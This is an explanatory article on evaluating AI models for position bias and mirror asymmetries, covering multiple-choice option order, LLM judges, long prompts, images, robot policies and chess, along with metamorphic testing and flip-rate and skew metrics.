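# Left and right, first and last: testing whether AI models treat mirrored and reordered inputs alike

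## What these asymmetries are and why ordinary scores miss them

An asymmetry is a difference in how an AI model responds to two inputs that are mirror images or reorderings of each other. Evaluators look for asymmetries by changing something that should not matter, such as the order of the options in an exam question, and comparing the model's two answers. A model whose answers often differ can still score well on a standard test.

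An evaluator asks a model which metal is liquid at room temperature and lists the options as A) mercury, B) iron, C) copper, D) tin. The model correctly answers "A". The evaluator then moves the last option to the top, giving A) tin, B) mercury, C) iron, D) copper, and the model answers "A" again. Its answer has changed from mercury to tin, so the first reply no longer looks like evidence that the model knows which metal is liquid. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) counts changes by the text of the chosen option, not its letter, so a model that always answers "A" is counted as changing its answer whenever a different option is listed first.

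A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. To mark a multiple-choice question, evaluators often compare only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and take the highest. "A" can have the highest probability because of the text beside it, or because the model favors that letter whatever the text. The effect of this preference can be very large in small models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put every correct answer in MMLU, a standard exam covering 57 subjects, at the same letter. With five sample questions and answers in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct answers moved from A to B. Without the samples, the gap between its best and worst letter was 15.3 points. For the far larger GPT-5.2, the gap was 2.2 points with the samples and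 3.6 without them.

### Judges, long prompts, images and robots

Developers also use language models as judges, giving them a question and two candidate answers and asking which answer is better. Swapping the order of the answers should not change the winner. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested this with four judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with reference verdicts. The judges' original verdicts matched the reference 60–69% of the time on pairs where the same answer won in both orders, and 47–51% of the time, which is about chance, on pairs where the winner changed.

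How often the swap changes a verdict depends on the judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), it changed 32% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% of those of the stronger MiniMax-M2.7. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports, however, that position bias has almost disappeared from the language-model judges of 2026. These results need not conflict, because a judge can favor the first candidate on some pairs and the second on equally many others, which leaves it with no overall preference even though its verdicts still depend on the order. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) point out in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* that a model insensitive to order cannot have an overall preference for a position, but that the reverse does not hold.

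Tests with long prompts change the position of a fact or a task. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) placed facts at different depths of long texts. Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2-chat retrieved them almost perfectly at every depth, while Claude-4.5-haiku's accuracy on inferences from the facts fell to nearly 50% in the middle and recovered toward the end. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed school math problems among about 64,000 tokens of other problems with worked solutions. MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of them at the end of the prompt and 8% in the middle. The gap vanished when the surrounding text was unrelated prose, so position alone did not cause the failure.

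A vision-language model takes an image and a question and produces text. Its vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and marks each with a code for its position, and a language model then processes the encoded patches together with the question. If a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, the correct answer changes from "left" to "right" when the image is mirrored. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 383 left–right questions, once with the original image and once with the image flipped. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" on 71.0% of the original images, although "left" was correct for only 47.8%. On 46.0% of the questions it gave the same answer for both versions of the image, so one of the two answers had to be wrong.

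A learned robot policy takes in readings of the scene from cameras or other sensors, the state of the robot's joints and often a written instruction, and outputs the robot's next movements. In *Morphologically Equivariant Flow Matching for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation*, Siebenborn, Ordoñez Apraez and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary policy to put a can in a bowl with a robot's left arm, and it succeeded in all ten trials. When they mirrored the scene so that the task fell to the right arm, the policy failed all ten.

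### Invariance, equivariance and position bias

In all these cases the evaluator compares *f*(*x*), the model's output for an input *x*, with *f*(*gx*), its output after some change *g* to that input, such as a new order or a flip. The comparison needs a valid transformation, meaning a change after which the evaluator knows what the correct output must be, relative to the original. Sometimes the output should stay the same, which is invariance:

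*f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*)

In other tasks the output should change in the matching way, which is equivariance:

*f*(*gx*) = *g′f*(*x*)

Here *g′* is the change to the output that corresponds to *g*. If *g* flips the image, *g′* exchanges the words "left" and "right". Su, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control*, explain that under this formula, transforming the input and then running the model gives the same result as running the model and then transforming the output.

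A single question can call for both. Swapping the options in the liquid-metal question should leave the text of the model's choice invariant but move its letter from A to B. A model that always answers "A" does the opposite, keeping the letter and changing the text. Likewise, flipping a photograph should not affect the answer to "is there a cup?" but should reverse the answer to "which side is it on?".

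An equivariant robot policy responds to a mirrored situation with the mirrored movement, but the movement itself can be lopsided. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (Mittal, Rudin and colleagues, 2024) discusses a four-legged robot that has to climb a tall box, which takes an irregular, lopsided sequence of steps. If the robot's front and back are alike and the box is behind it, the matching behavior is to climb backward, with the hind legs doing what the front legs would have done. Trained policies may instead turn the robot around and climb forward, reusing what they learned for one direction. The robot reaches the top either way, so a count of successes would miss the asymmetry, even though turning around takes extra time and energy.

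Position bias is a systematic preference for, or better use of, whatever is at a particular place in the input. Primacy is an advantage for what comes first, and recency is an advantage for what comes last. Claude-4.5-haiku's weaker performance on material in the middle of long texts combines the two. Letter preference, a tendency to choose a label such as "A" regardless of the text attached to it, differs from position bias in principle. But A is nearly always the first option on an exam, so letter preference and primacy cannot be distinguished in the usual format.

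Researchers knew of order effects in people long before they tested language models. Duffy's *Response Order Effects* summarizes research showing that survey respondents tend to choose answers from the top of a list they read and from the end of a list they hear. Krosnick and Alwin's *An evaluation of a cognitive theory of response-order effects in survey measurement* tested a psychological explanation with an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. Order also affects elections. Koppell and Steen's *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes* studied New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, where the order of names rotated by precinct. In 71 of 79 contests, candidates won a larger share of the vote when listed first than in any other position, and in seven of those 71, the advantage was larger than the winner's margin. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner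 and Bernhard's *Alphabet Soup* examined more than 29,000 local elections in California and found that all candidates gained from being listed first.

Rotating the names on a ballot spreads the advantage of a favorable position among the candidates, but voters still favor that position. Exam writers similarly spread the correct answers across the letters so that a student who marks "A" throughout gains nothing, and people who build exams for AI models have adopted the practice.

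### How a score hides the fault

Suppose an exam has 100 questions with four options each. A model knows the answers to 60 and picks A on the other 40. If the correct answers fall evenly on the four letters, A is right for 10 of those 40, and the model scores 70%. A second model knows the same 60 answers and guesses at random on the rest. It can also expect 10 lucky hits, and also scores 70%. The two come apart only when the correct answers move:

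| Where the correct answers stand | Knows 60%, otherwise picks A | Knows 60%, otherwise guesses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly on A, B, C and D | 70% | 70% |
| Always at A | 100% | 70% |
| Never at A | 60% | 70% |

As a measure of knowledge, 70% is a fair mark for both models, since both know equally much. The difference between them matters in use, because random errors tend to cancel out over many cases and errors that all favor one position do not. Suppose both models judge 100 pairs of answers from two equally good systems, and each can decide 60 pairs, 30 for either system. The guesser splits the remaining 40 about evenly and finds a tie. The other model awards all 40 to whichever system the evaluator listed first, and that system wins 70 to 30. Ordinary scoring leaves out the measures that separate the two models, chiefly the flip rate (how often the chosen content changes with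 the order) and the positional skew (how unevenly those changing answers are spread across the positions).

Averaging over a balanced answer key hides this information, even though the key is balanced to make the exam fair. Li and colleagues note that MMLU spreads its correct answers evenly over the letters, so its usual score is the 70% in the top row of the table. Averages over two sides or several places have the same effect. In simulation, the ordinary policy of Siebenborn and colleagues opened a cabinet in 89% of trials in the arrangement it was trained on and in none of the mirrored ones, for an average of 44%. A policy that succeeded in 44% of trials on each side would have the same average. Su and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to push open doors, using only doors hinged on one side, and its average success over both kinds of door was 43.4%. They also computed a symmetry index,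 the difference between the two success rates divided by their mean, which was 199.96%. An index of 200% means that the policy never succeeds on one side. If the test used equal numbers of both doors, the policy must have opened about 87% of one kind and almost none of the other.

Testing in one fixed order also hides the fault, because the model never sees the reordered version. CV-Bench, from which Cui and colleagues took their left–right questions, always lists "left" as option A, so a model that favors the word "left" and a model that favors the letter A would give identical answers. The standard test also leaves out mirrored images. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 73.1% on the original images, but it was right about both the image and its mirror image on only 186 of the 383 questions, or 49%. For the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B the figures are 90.1% and 85%, so the fixed presentation overstates the weaker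 model's ability by much more. Benchmarks for long prompts have a related gap. Zhang and colleagues audited 11 of them and found none that controls the position of a reasoning task together with the surrounding text and the length. In the benchmarks built from real documents, the evidence stays wherever the original writer put it.

Sometimes the test does vary its inputs, but they are skewed the same way as the training data. *RoboSTD* (2026) sampled 10,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot data, and found that 64.3% of the events it located took place in the right half of the workspace. It also tested π0, a pretrained policy, on ten simulated tasks. π0 succeeded on 75.9% of attempts with the right arm and 66.3% with the left. ACT, a policy without pretraining, showed almost no gap (50.4% and 50.0%). This is consistent with π0 having learned the imbalance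 from its data, although the two policies differ in other ways too. On a test with the same mix of right and left as the recordings, π0 would score about 72.5%, slightly above the 71.1% it scores on an even mix, and that single score would hide the gap of nearly ten points between the arms.

A shared lean does more damage when it lets a model succeed by a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes it right. If the red cup was always on the right during training, a robot can obey "pick up the red cup" by reaching to the right. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, tested for this by putting objects in places that were no harder to reach but where they had never appeared in the training data. In the harder versions of their tests, the policies remained much better at carrying out a grasp than at picking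 up the object named in the instruction. If the test had kept the objects in their usual places, a policy that had learned those places could have scored as well as one that had learned the objects' names.

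## Deciding which mirrored or reordered inputs should give the same answer

Before changing an input, an evaluator has to work out how the change affects the correct answer. The answer may stay the same, change predictably, or stop being defined. Mirroring a photograph of a wall clock can have any of these effects, depending on the question and the dial. The answer to "is there a clock?" is still yes. If the dial has no numerals, a clock that showed 2:00 now shows 10:00, and the evaluator can find the new time by subtracting the old one from 12:00. If the dial has numerals, they appear reversed, and the time could be read as 2:00 from the numerals or 10:00 from the position of the hands. Neither answer is clearly right, so the question of what time it is does not belong in the test.

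### Metamorphic testing

This way of testing comes from software engineering. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes a way to find errors in programs whose outputs are hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if the program reports a distance of 34 from *c* to *a*, it should also report 34 from *a* to *c*, and a tester can check that without knowing the true distance. Chen and colleagues put an error into such a program and showed that the reversed query, together with queries about two parts of the route, could expose it.

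The rule that links the two outputs, now usually called a metamorphic relation, may hold only under certain conditions. When a program finds the shortest route between two places, reversing the trip must give the same distance only if every link works in both directions. In a city with one-way streets, the way back may be longer. The tester should also compare only the distances, because two different routes can be equally short. In a system of equations, swapping two equations leaves the solution unchanged, which is invariance. Swapping the columns of coefficients for two unknowns swaps their values in the solution, which is equivariance.

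*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to language models in CheckList, a method and software tool for writing tests. A CheckList invariance test makes a change that should leave the output alone, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make a model rate it as more positive. Neither test requires labeled tweets.

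In one of their invariance tests, Ribeiro and colleagues had models judge whether two questions ask the same thing, then swapped the order of the questions. The swap changed the answer on 4.4% of pairs for BERT and 2.2% for RoBERTa, two language models of the time that were both about 91% accurate on the standard test.

### Common transformations and their exceptions

| Change to the input | What happens to the correct output | Exceptions |
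|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the options of an exam question | The text of the answer stays the same and its letter moves | "All of the above"; "both a) and b)"; options in numerical order |
| Swap two candidates in front of a judge | The winner stays the same and its label moves | One candidate replies to the other or revises it |
| Move a document within a prompt | The answer stays the same | Search results ranked by relevance; instructions where later ones override earlier ones |
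| Flip an image | The objects stay the same; "left" and "right" trade places | Writing; clocks with numerals; the side of the road; the position of organs |
| Mirror a robot's task | The correct movement becomes its mirror image | One-armed robots; worn or uneven hardware; screws |

Before exam options are shuffled, someone has to check for options that refer to each other. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a benchmark of Portuguese law, had to shuffle its options because GPT-4o, which generated the questions, tended to make the second option correct. Eighteen questions had options such as "all of the above" or "both options a) and b)". If an option cited another by its letter, the developers kept the original order. If the last option meant "all of the above" or "none of the above", they shuffled only the options before it.

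Removing options is riskier than shuffling them. If the only false option above "all of the above" is deleted, "all of the above" changes from wrong to right. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) used questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, cut down to four options each, and 3 of its 400 questions kept an "all of the above" or "none of the above" option whose meaning the cut could have changed.

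Options in numerical order are a milder exception. If a question lists 10, 20, 30 and 40, shuffling them does not change which number is correct. But exam writers usually sort numbers, so a model may make mistakes on a shuffled list because the format is unfamiliar. Reversing the list instead moves every option while keeping the numbers sorted.

The order of whole questions can matter too, at least for people. *A tale of two test setups* (2019) shuffled a physics test for university students. Shuffling questions that depended on each other affected scores, but shuffling standalone questions did not. Of the four questions affected when students took the test before the course, three concerned Coulomb's law and were written to be answered in sequence.

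Evaluators can still test a model in some cases where reordering the input should change the answer. Suppose a prompt contains "reply in French" and later "reply in English", and the model has been told that later instructions override earlier ones. Swapping the two should change the language of the answer from English to French. Search results are harder to test if the prompt says they are ranked by relevance, because a document's position is then evidence of its value, and the evaluator can't say exactly how much moving it should affect the answer. If the statement about ranking is deleted, reordering the documents should again leave the answer unchanged.

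For images, whether a flip should change the answer depends on the question. Flipping a street scene puts a lawful driver on the wrong side of the road, which changes the answer to "is this driver breaking the law?" but not to "how many cars are there?". The mirrored robot task works only if the robot's body can make the mirrored movement and the object allows it. An ordinary screw tightens clockwise, so a robot that mirrors the tightening movement will loosen it.

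The evaluator must also change every other part of the input that depends on the mirroring or reordering. If the question is "what color is the cup on the left?" and the evaluator flips only the image, the question now refers to a different cup, so the evaluator also has to change "left" to "right". In *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026), the first step in diagnosing an asymmetry is to state what the symmetry acts on and then check that the data are symmetric too.

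### How photographs differ from their reflections

An input can be more common than its mirror image even when both have the same correct answer. If a photograph of a man wearing a watch is mirrored, it still shows a man wearing a watch, but the watch is now probably on his right wrist, where fewer people wear one. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to tell photographs from their reflections, as a measure of how much the two differ. If every scene were as common as its mirror image, no network could do better than 50% accuracy.

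The researchers used about 700,000 Instagram photographs of people and gave the network each training photograph in both its original and flipped form. The network had already been trained to recognize objects, which they hoped would steer it toward the content of the pictures. It reached 92% accuracy on photographs outside the training set.

Part of that success had nothing to do with the scene. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the network often lit up near the corners, where JPEG compression leaves faint, lopsided traces. Cropping each picture at random made these traces less useful. Lin and colleagues then also removed photographs containing text, and tested every version of the network on a more general collection from Flickr:

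| Training photographs | Accuracy on Instagram | Accuracy on Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| All, resized | 92% | 57% |
| All, randomly cropped | 80% | 59% |
| Without text, randomly cropped | 74% | 55% |

Cropping lowered accuracy on Instagram by 12 points and slightly raised it on Flickr, as expected if the first network had relied on traces found only in the Instagram files. The 74% figure is the better guide to how asymmetric the scenes themselves are, although some of the remaining cues looked like processing traces. Accuracy was lower on Flickr, which includes landscapes and close-ups, and this suggests that much of the asymmetry comes from people and the things they wear and hold.

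Lin and colleagues grouped the photographs by the region that influenced the network most. Text was the strongest cue, followed by others such as watches, shirt collars (which usually button on a consistent side), shirt pockets, and phones held up to take a picture in a mirror. A separate network trained on portraits reached 81% accuracy, and 60% on a second collection of faces. Among the portraits with a visible parting, about two in three people parted their hair in the same direction, and more than two thirds looked toward the left. The researchers offer these as preliminary explanations of what the network had learned.

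A flipped photograph can look ordinary even when the object in it differs from its mirror image. A right hand is not the same shape as a left hand, but both are about equally common, so a flipped picture of a hand looks ordinary. Conversely, a symmetrical object will look unusual when flipped if people photograph it from only one side.

The result makes a failure harder to interpret. If a model finds the cup in a photograph and misses it in the reflection, one of its answers is wrong, and the flip was a valid test. But the model may have failed because the flipped picture was unfamiliar, not because it confuses left and right. Choosing scenes that look natural both ways does not rule this out, because Lin and colleagues found that the processing inside a camera, combined with JPEG compression, can leave traces of the original orientation that people cannot see and that survive cropping.

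### Testing whether a dataset is symmetric

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, turned the same idea into a general test for any set of changes, including rotations and reorderings. The procedure is:

1. Divide the examples at random into two equal groups.
2. Apply a randomly chosen change to each example in one group, and leave the other group alone.
3. Train a small classifier to tell which group an example came from.
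4. Measure its accuracy on new examples prepared in the same way.

An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier found no asymmetry. The highest possible accuracy depends on how many versions of each example exist. Suppose there are *r* versions and the dataset uses *m* of them equally often. The best classifier answers "original" whenever it sees one of the *m* usual versions. It is then right about every unchanged example, and wrong about a changed one only when the random change happens to produce a usual version, which has probability *m*/*r*. Its accuracy is therefore:

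1 − *m*/(2*r*)

Handwritten digits almost always stand upright, so with four quarter-turns the classifier's maximum accuracy is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. It scored 86.9% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. If an exam always lists four numerical options in ascending order, the options have 24 possible orders and the maximum accuracy is 97.9%.

A left–right flip gives only two versions, so the ceiling is 75%. Scores from this test are therefore not comparable with those of Lin and colleagues, who flipped every image in the second group, making their ceiling 100%. For an ideal classifier, 80% in their design would correspond to 65% here.

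Lawrence and colleagues found strong asymmetries in every standard dataset they examined. The classifier scored 93.9% on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes such as furniture, and 98.3% on QM9, a collection of small molecules. They also tested crystals written as text for a language model. The order of the atoms in the text has no physical meaning, but the classifier could tell original lists from shuffled ones 95% of the time, so the lists must have followed some convention.

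A model can exploit such a convention and still score well on an ordinary test. A network trained on shapes in their usual orientation classified 78.1% of new shapes correctly, but only 16.9% when the researchers rotated the new shapes at random. A network also trained on rotated shapes scored about 62% whether or not the new shapes were rotated. A chair lying on its side is still a chair, so the drop to 16.9% is a real failure.

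Rotated handwritten digits usually still have a correct answer, even though an upside-down 6 resembles a 9. A network trained on rotated digits identified 97.6% of rotated test digits, so people evidently write 6s and 9s differently enough for the network to tell most of them apart. When an evaluator doubts that a changed input still has a correct answer, a similar experiment can settle the question.

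The classifier test does not show whether the asymmetry helps to predict the answers, so Lawrence and colleagues tried to predict each label from the example's orientation alone, before and after random rotation. Orientation alone gave the correct category for 12.5% of the ModelNet40 shapes, compared with 8.9% after rotation, so a model could use it as a shortcut. For the properties of QM9 molecules they report, the error rose by only 2–5% after rotation, so the molecules' very regular alignment carried little information about the answers.

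An evaluator who finds an asymmetry in a model should run both tests on its training data, if available. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* notes that lopsided data could instead explain a lopsided model. A score near 50% is weaker evidence that the data are symmetric than a high score is that they are lopsided, because a small classifier can miss an asymmetry that a large model has learned.

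### Chess positions whose value nobody knows

The best chess programs play far better than any person, so nobody can say whether their evaluation of a difficult position is correct. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value. If a program assigns very different values to the two positions, at least one of those values is wrong, even though nobody knows which.

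The rules of chess are less symmetric than the board. Pawns move in only one direction, so rotating the board by half a turn would make them move backward. Flipping left and right keeps the pawns' direction but breaks castling, a move in which the king and a rook move together from their starting squares. The king starts on the fifth file from the left, called *e*, and the flip puts it on the fourth, *d*, where it cannot castle. The original position and its reflection may therefore have different values if a player could castle in the original. For these reasons, Fluri and colleagues applied rotations and flips only to positions with no pawns and no castling rights.

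Swapping the colors is a valid test for any chess position. The evaluator flips the board from top to bottom, exchanges the black and white pieces and their castling rights, and gives the move to the other player. Pawns still advance in the right direction, and kings on the *e* file stay there.

They tested Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program that rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). For each pawnless position they tried all seven rotations and flips and recorded the largest difference in the ratings:

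| Change | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and flips | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Color swap | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but severe. In the worst published example, rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated chance of winning by 69%. The two rows don't fairly compare the changes themselves, because the first takes the worst of seven attempts and uses artificial positions, while the second uses positions from master-level games. An algorithm that repeatedly altered the most inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

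A violated relation does not always indicate a fault worth fixing. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study that had found many violations in Stockfish, another leading program. They got the same result when Stockfish looked only ten half-moves ahead, as in the original study, but it was much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games. They traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish examines possible moves. That order changes when the board is transformed, and a short search can end before the effect disappears. For every position they studied, the differences disappeared beyond some search depth. Two equivalent positions have exactly the same true value, but a program's estimates need only be close, so the evaluator has to choose a tolerance and test the program at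 the strength people actually use.

The color swap also shows that the expected relation depends on the form of the output. Leela rates a position from the perspective of the player to move, so its rating should stay the same. Many other programs score it from White's perspective, so the sign should reverse, for example from +0.25 pawns to −0.25. An evaluator who mixes up the two conventions will count correct answers as failures.

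*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a chess study that shares its title with the CheckList paper, tested six language models from late 2025 on similar pairs of positions, written in standard chess notation. It counted a pair as consistent if the two scores were within three pawns of each other. When the board was rotated 180 degrees, no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of pairs. The models often rejected the rotated position as illegal, and in 818 answers the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although each side had exactly one. The models had evidently misread the notation, so these failures are weak evidence of how they judge chess positions.

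For the left–right flip, 349 of the 500 original positions had castling rights, which Hu and colleagues removed from the mirrored versions. They kept a pair only if Stockfish scored its two positions within 0.8 pawns of each other, so the pairs are roughly equivalent. Fluri and colleagues excluded castling, which makes their pairs exactly equivalent. With a tolerance of three pawns, the difference probably matters little, but a stricter test would need to exclude castling.

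### Checking that the answer changes when it should

A program that rated every chess position as exactly equal would pass all these symmetry tests, including the color swap, because zero with its sign reversed is still zero. A model can pass an invariance test by ignoring the change, so an evaluator also needs pairs in which ignoring the change is an error. Hu and colleagues included positions one move apart that had almost identical notation but whose Stockfish evaluations differed by at least 0.8 pawns.

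CheckList tests both name swaps that preserve a question's meaning and name swaps that change it. "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?" mean the same thing, while "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" do not. RoBERTa failed every test of both kinds, labeling the questions about relatives as different and the questions about hurting as the same. Yet when Ribeiro and colleagues swapped the order of the two questions, rather than the names within them, RoBERTa's answer changed on only 2.2% of pairs.

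A flipped photograph can be used to ask both a question whose answer should stay the same, such as what object it shows, and one whose answer should change, such as which side the object is on. A model that ignores the flip can still correctly identify a cup, but it will fail to switch the side.

Inputs without a valid answer can also be used as tests if the prompt tells the model how to handle them. Hu and colleagues asked for an empty score if a position was illegal. The six models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of 500 illegal positions. A high rejection rate is good only if the model also accepts legal positions, but the same models wrongly rejected 1,324 of the legal rotated positions.

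A model can keep its answer when it should, change it when it should, and still be wrong. For example, a model that confuses "left" with "right" will change its answer each time the image is flipped, as it should, but will get every left-right question wrong. Where correct answers are known, the evaluator should also score each answer against them.

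## Choosing the orderings and computing the scores

Four options have 24 possible orders, and an evaluator has to run the model on the question again for each one they try. The choice of orders also affects the scores, because some selections make an unbiased model look biased.

### The cost and coverage of each design

Shuffling an exam once removes any pattern from its answer key, but finding a change in the model's answers takes at least two orders.

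Two random orders are often too alike to reveal position bias. Of the 23 ways to reorder four options, 14 leave at least one in place. Reversing the list moves all four, but it only swaps A with D and B with C. If a model favors positions A and D equally over B and C, the reversal doesn't change any option's advantage, so the model's answer stays the same.

A rotation set has *K* orderings of *K* options, in which each option appears once in each position. The simplest way to make one is to keep moving the last option to the top until the original order returns. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues used rotations because running all *K*! orderings would have taken too much compute (*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, 2023). With two options, as in most tests of judges, the rotation set, the original order plus its reversal, and the full set all contain the same two orders.

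Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, measured how well the flip rate from a few orders predicts the flip rate from all of them. They ran ten models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 17 sets of exam questions in every possible order. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the full flip rate that each design with fewer orders accounts for, so a perfect prediction would score 1.

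| Design | Runs per question, 4 options | Runs per question, 10 options | Every option equally often at every position? | R² with the full flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random orders | 2 | 2 | No | 0.48 |
| An order and its reverse | 2 | 2 | Only with two options | 0.83 |
| *K* random orders | 4 | 10 | No | 0.94 |
| Rotation set | 4 | 10 | Yes | 0.95 |
| All *K*! orderings | 24 | 3,628,800 | Yes | 1 |

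The 0.48 depends on which two orders the researchers drew. When they drew 100 random pairs for each exam, the flip rate varied more from pair to pair than most other scores did. An evaluator who can run only one order can use the probability the model gives the correct answer, which predicted the full flip rate with an R² of about 0.89. That is good enough for comparing models, but it doesn't show which positions a model favors.

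A high R² means a design ranks models correctly, even if its flip rates are too low. Ok and colleagues ran eight models on four exams in all 24 orders. The average flip rate was 47.2% over all orders and 37.7% over the rotations. For a typical combination of model and exam, testing only the rotations missed about a quarter of the questions that flip, but it ranked the combinations almost the same way.

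Rotations miss some flips because they move all the options together. Suppose iron is the wrong option the model is most likely to choose. The correct answer and iron can occupy 12 different pairs of positions, and the rotation set covers only four of them. Other balanced sets of four orders have the same limitation. Ok and colleagues tried 11 of these sets and found nearly the same average flip rate in each. But in each alternative set, about one in ten of the questions that were stable under rotation flipped, so a flip rate from rotations is a minimum.

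With long option lists, even *K* runs may take too much computation. *Maya a1* (2026) uses every rotation for short lists and random orders for long ones. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) treats averaging over orders and storing the model's weights more precisely as alternative ways to use a fixed amount of computation on a small model.

### Why every option should visit every position

One sign of position bias is that a model picks some letters more often than others. To measure this, an evaluator can calculate each letter's share of the model's answers across all questions and orders, then take the standard deviation of the shares. Ok and colleagues call this the pooled standard deviation. With four options, it is zero when each letter receives 25% of the answers.

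An unbiased model can also produce uneven shares. Suppose the correct answer is A on 40% of an exam's questions, and B, C and D on 20% each. A model that knows every answer will pick A 40% of the time. If the reverse order is added, the shares are still uneven. The model picks A and D 30% of the time each, and B and C 20% each, so the pooled standard deviation is 0.05 even though the model has no bias. Over a rotation set, each correct answer appears once at every letter, so the same model's shares are exactly even.

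Balancing only the correct answer is not enough. If a model always falls for the same wrong option, the positions of that option will affect the shares too. The table shows the four rotations of the earlier question about which metal is liquid at room temperature, with the letters that three models would pick:

| Options A, B, C, D | Always chooses mercury | Always chooses copper | Always chooses A |
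|---|---|---|---|
| mercury, iron, copper, tin | A | C | A |
| tin, mercury, iron, copper | B | D | A |
| copper, tin, mercury, iron | C | A | A |
| iron, copper, tin, mercury | D | B | A |

Each option appears once in every position, so a model that always chooses mercury picks every letter once, as does a model that always chooses copper. A question that never flips therefore adds the same number of answers to every letter, whether the answers are right or wrong, and only questions that flip can make the shares uneven.

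### Splitting the pooled score into flip rate and skew

Ok and colleagues turn this observation into an exact formula. Let *F* be the flip rate, and let *g*(*r*) be the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on position *r*. The questions that do not flip make up 1 − *F* of the exam and put 1/*K* of their answers on each position. Position *r*'s share of all the answers, *f*(*r*), is the weighted average of the two groups:

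*f*(*r*) = (1 − *F*)/*K* + *F g*(*r*)

Subtracting 1/*K* from both sides gives the distance from an even share:

*f*(*r*) − 1/*K* = *F* (*g*(*r*) − 1/*K*)

At every position, the share of all answers is *F* times as far from even as the share of the flipping questions' answers. To get the standard deviation, square these distances, average them over the positions and take the square root. The factor *F* carries through:

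SD(*f*) = *F* × SD(*g*)

SD(*g*) is the positional skew, so the pooled standard deviation equals the flip rate times the positional skew. An evaluator can calculate all three without knowing the correct answers.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 four-option questions under all four rotations, giving 4,000 answers per model:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 300 | 100 |
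| Their answers on A, B, C, D | 480, 300, 240, 180 | 294, 35, 35, 36 |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 1,180, 1,000, 940, 880 | 1,194, 935, 935, 936 |
| Flip rate | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Positional skew | 0.0935 | 0.280 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 0.028 | 0.028 |

For Model X, the four letters' shares of the answers to flipping questions are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. These differ from 0.25 by 0.15, 0, −0.05 and −0.10. The squared differences average 0.00875, whose square root is 0.0935, and multiplying that by 0.30 gives 0.028. The row for all answers gives the same result directly. Model X's 700 stable questions add 700 answers to each letter, which makes the shares of all answers 0.295, 0.25, 0.235 and 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.028.

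The two models have the same pooled score but different faults. The order of the options changes Model X's answer on nearly a third of the questions, but those answers lean only mildly toward "A". For Model Y, the order changes the answer on one question in ten, and 74% of the answers to those questions are "A". Model X is the greater concern for someone who relies on individual answers.

Ok and colleagues found this in real models when they tested 41 of them on 12 exams. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on one exam and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on another had nearly the same pooled standard deviation, but from opposite combinations of flip rate and skew. The researchers also compared base models with the versions their developers had trained further. In 16% of the cases where both the pooled score and the flip rate clearly changed, they moved in opposite directions. Methods for correcting the bias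 also differ in whether they mainly reduce the flip rate or the skew.

The highest possible skew depends on the number of options, *K*. If every answer to the flipping questions falls on one letter, the skew is √(*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 0.5 for two options, 0.433 for four and 0.3 for ten. An evaluator should therefore compare skews only between exams with the same number of options.

A pooled score of zero does not rule out order effects, because opposite preferences can cancel out. Liusie and colleagues measure sensitivity to order separately from overall preference for particular letters. They use the model's probabilities instead of its final choices, which can reveal an order effect too small to change the chosen answer. Their permutation sensitivity is the average difference between the probabilities that a model gives to the same options in two different orders. Their positional bias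 is the difference between each letter's average probability and an even split.

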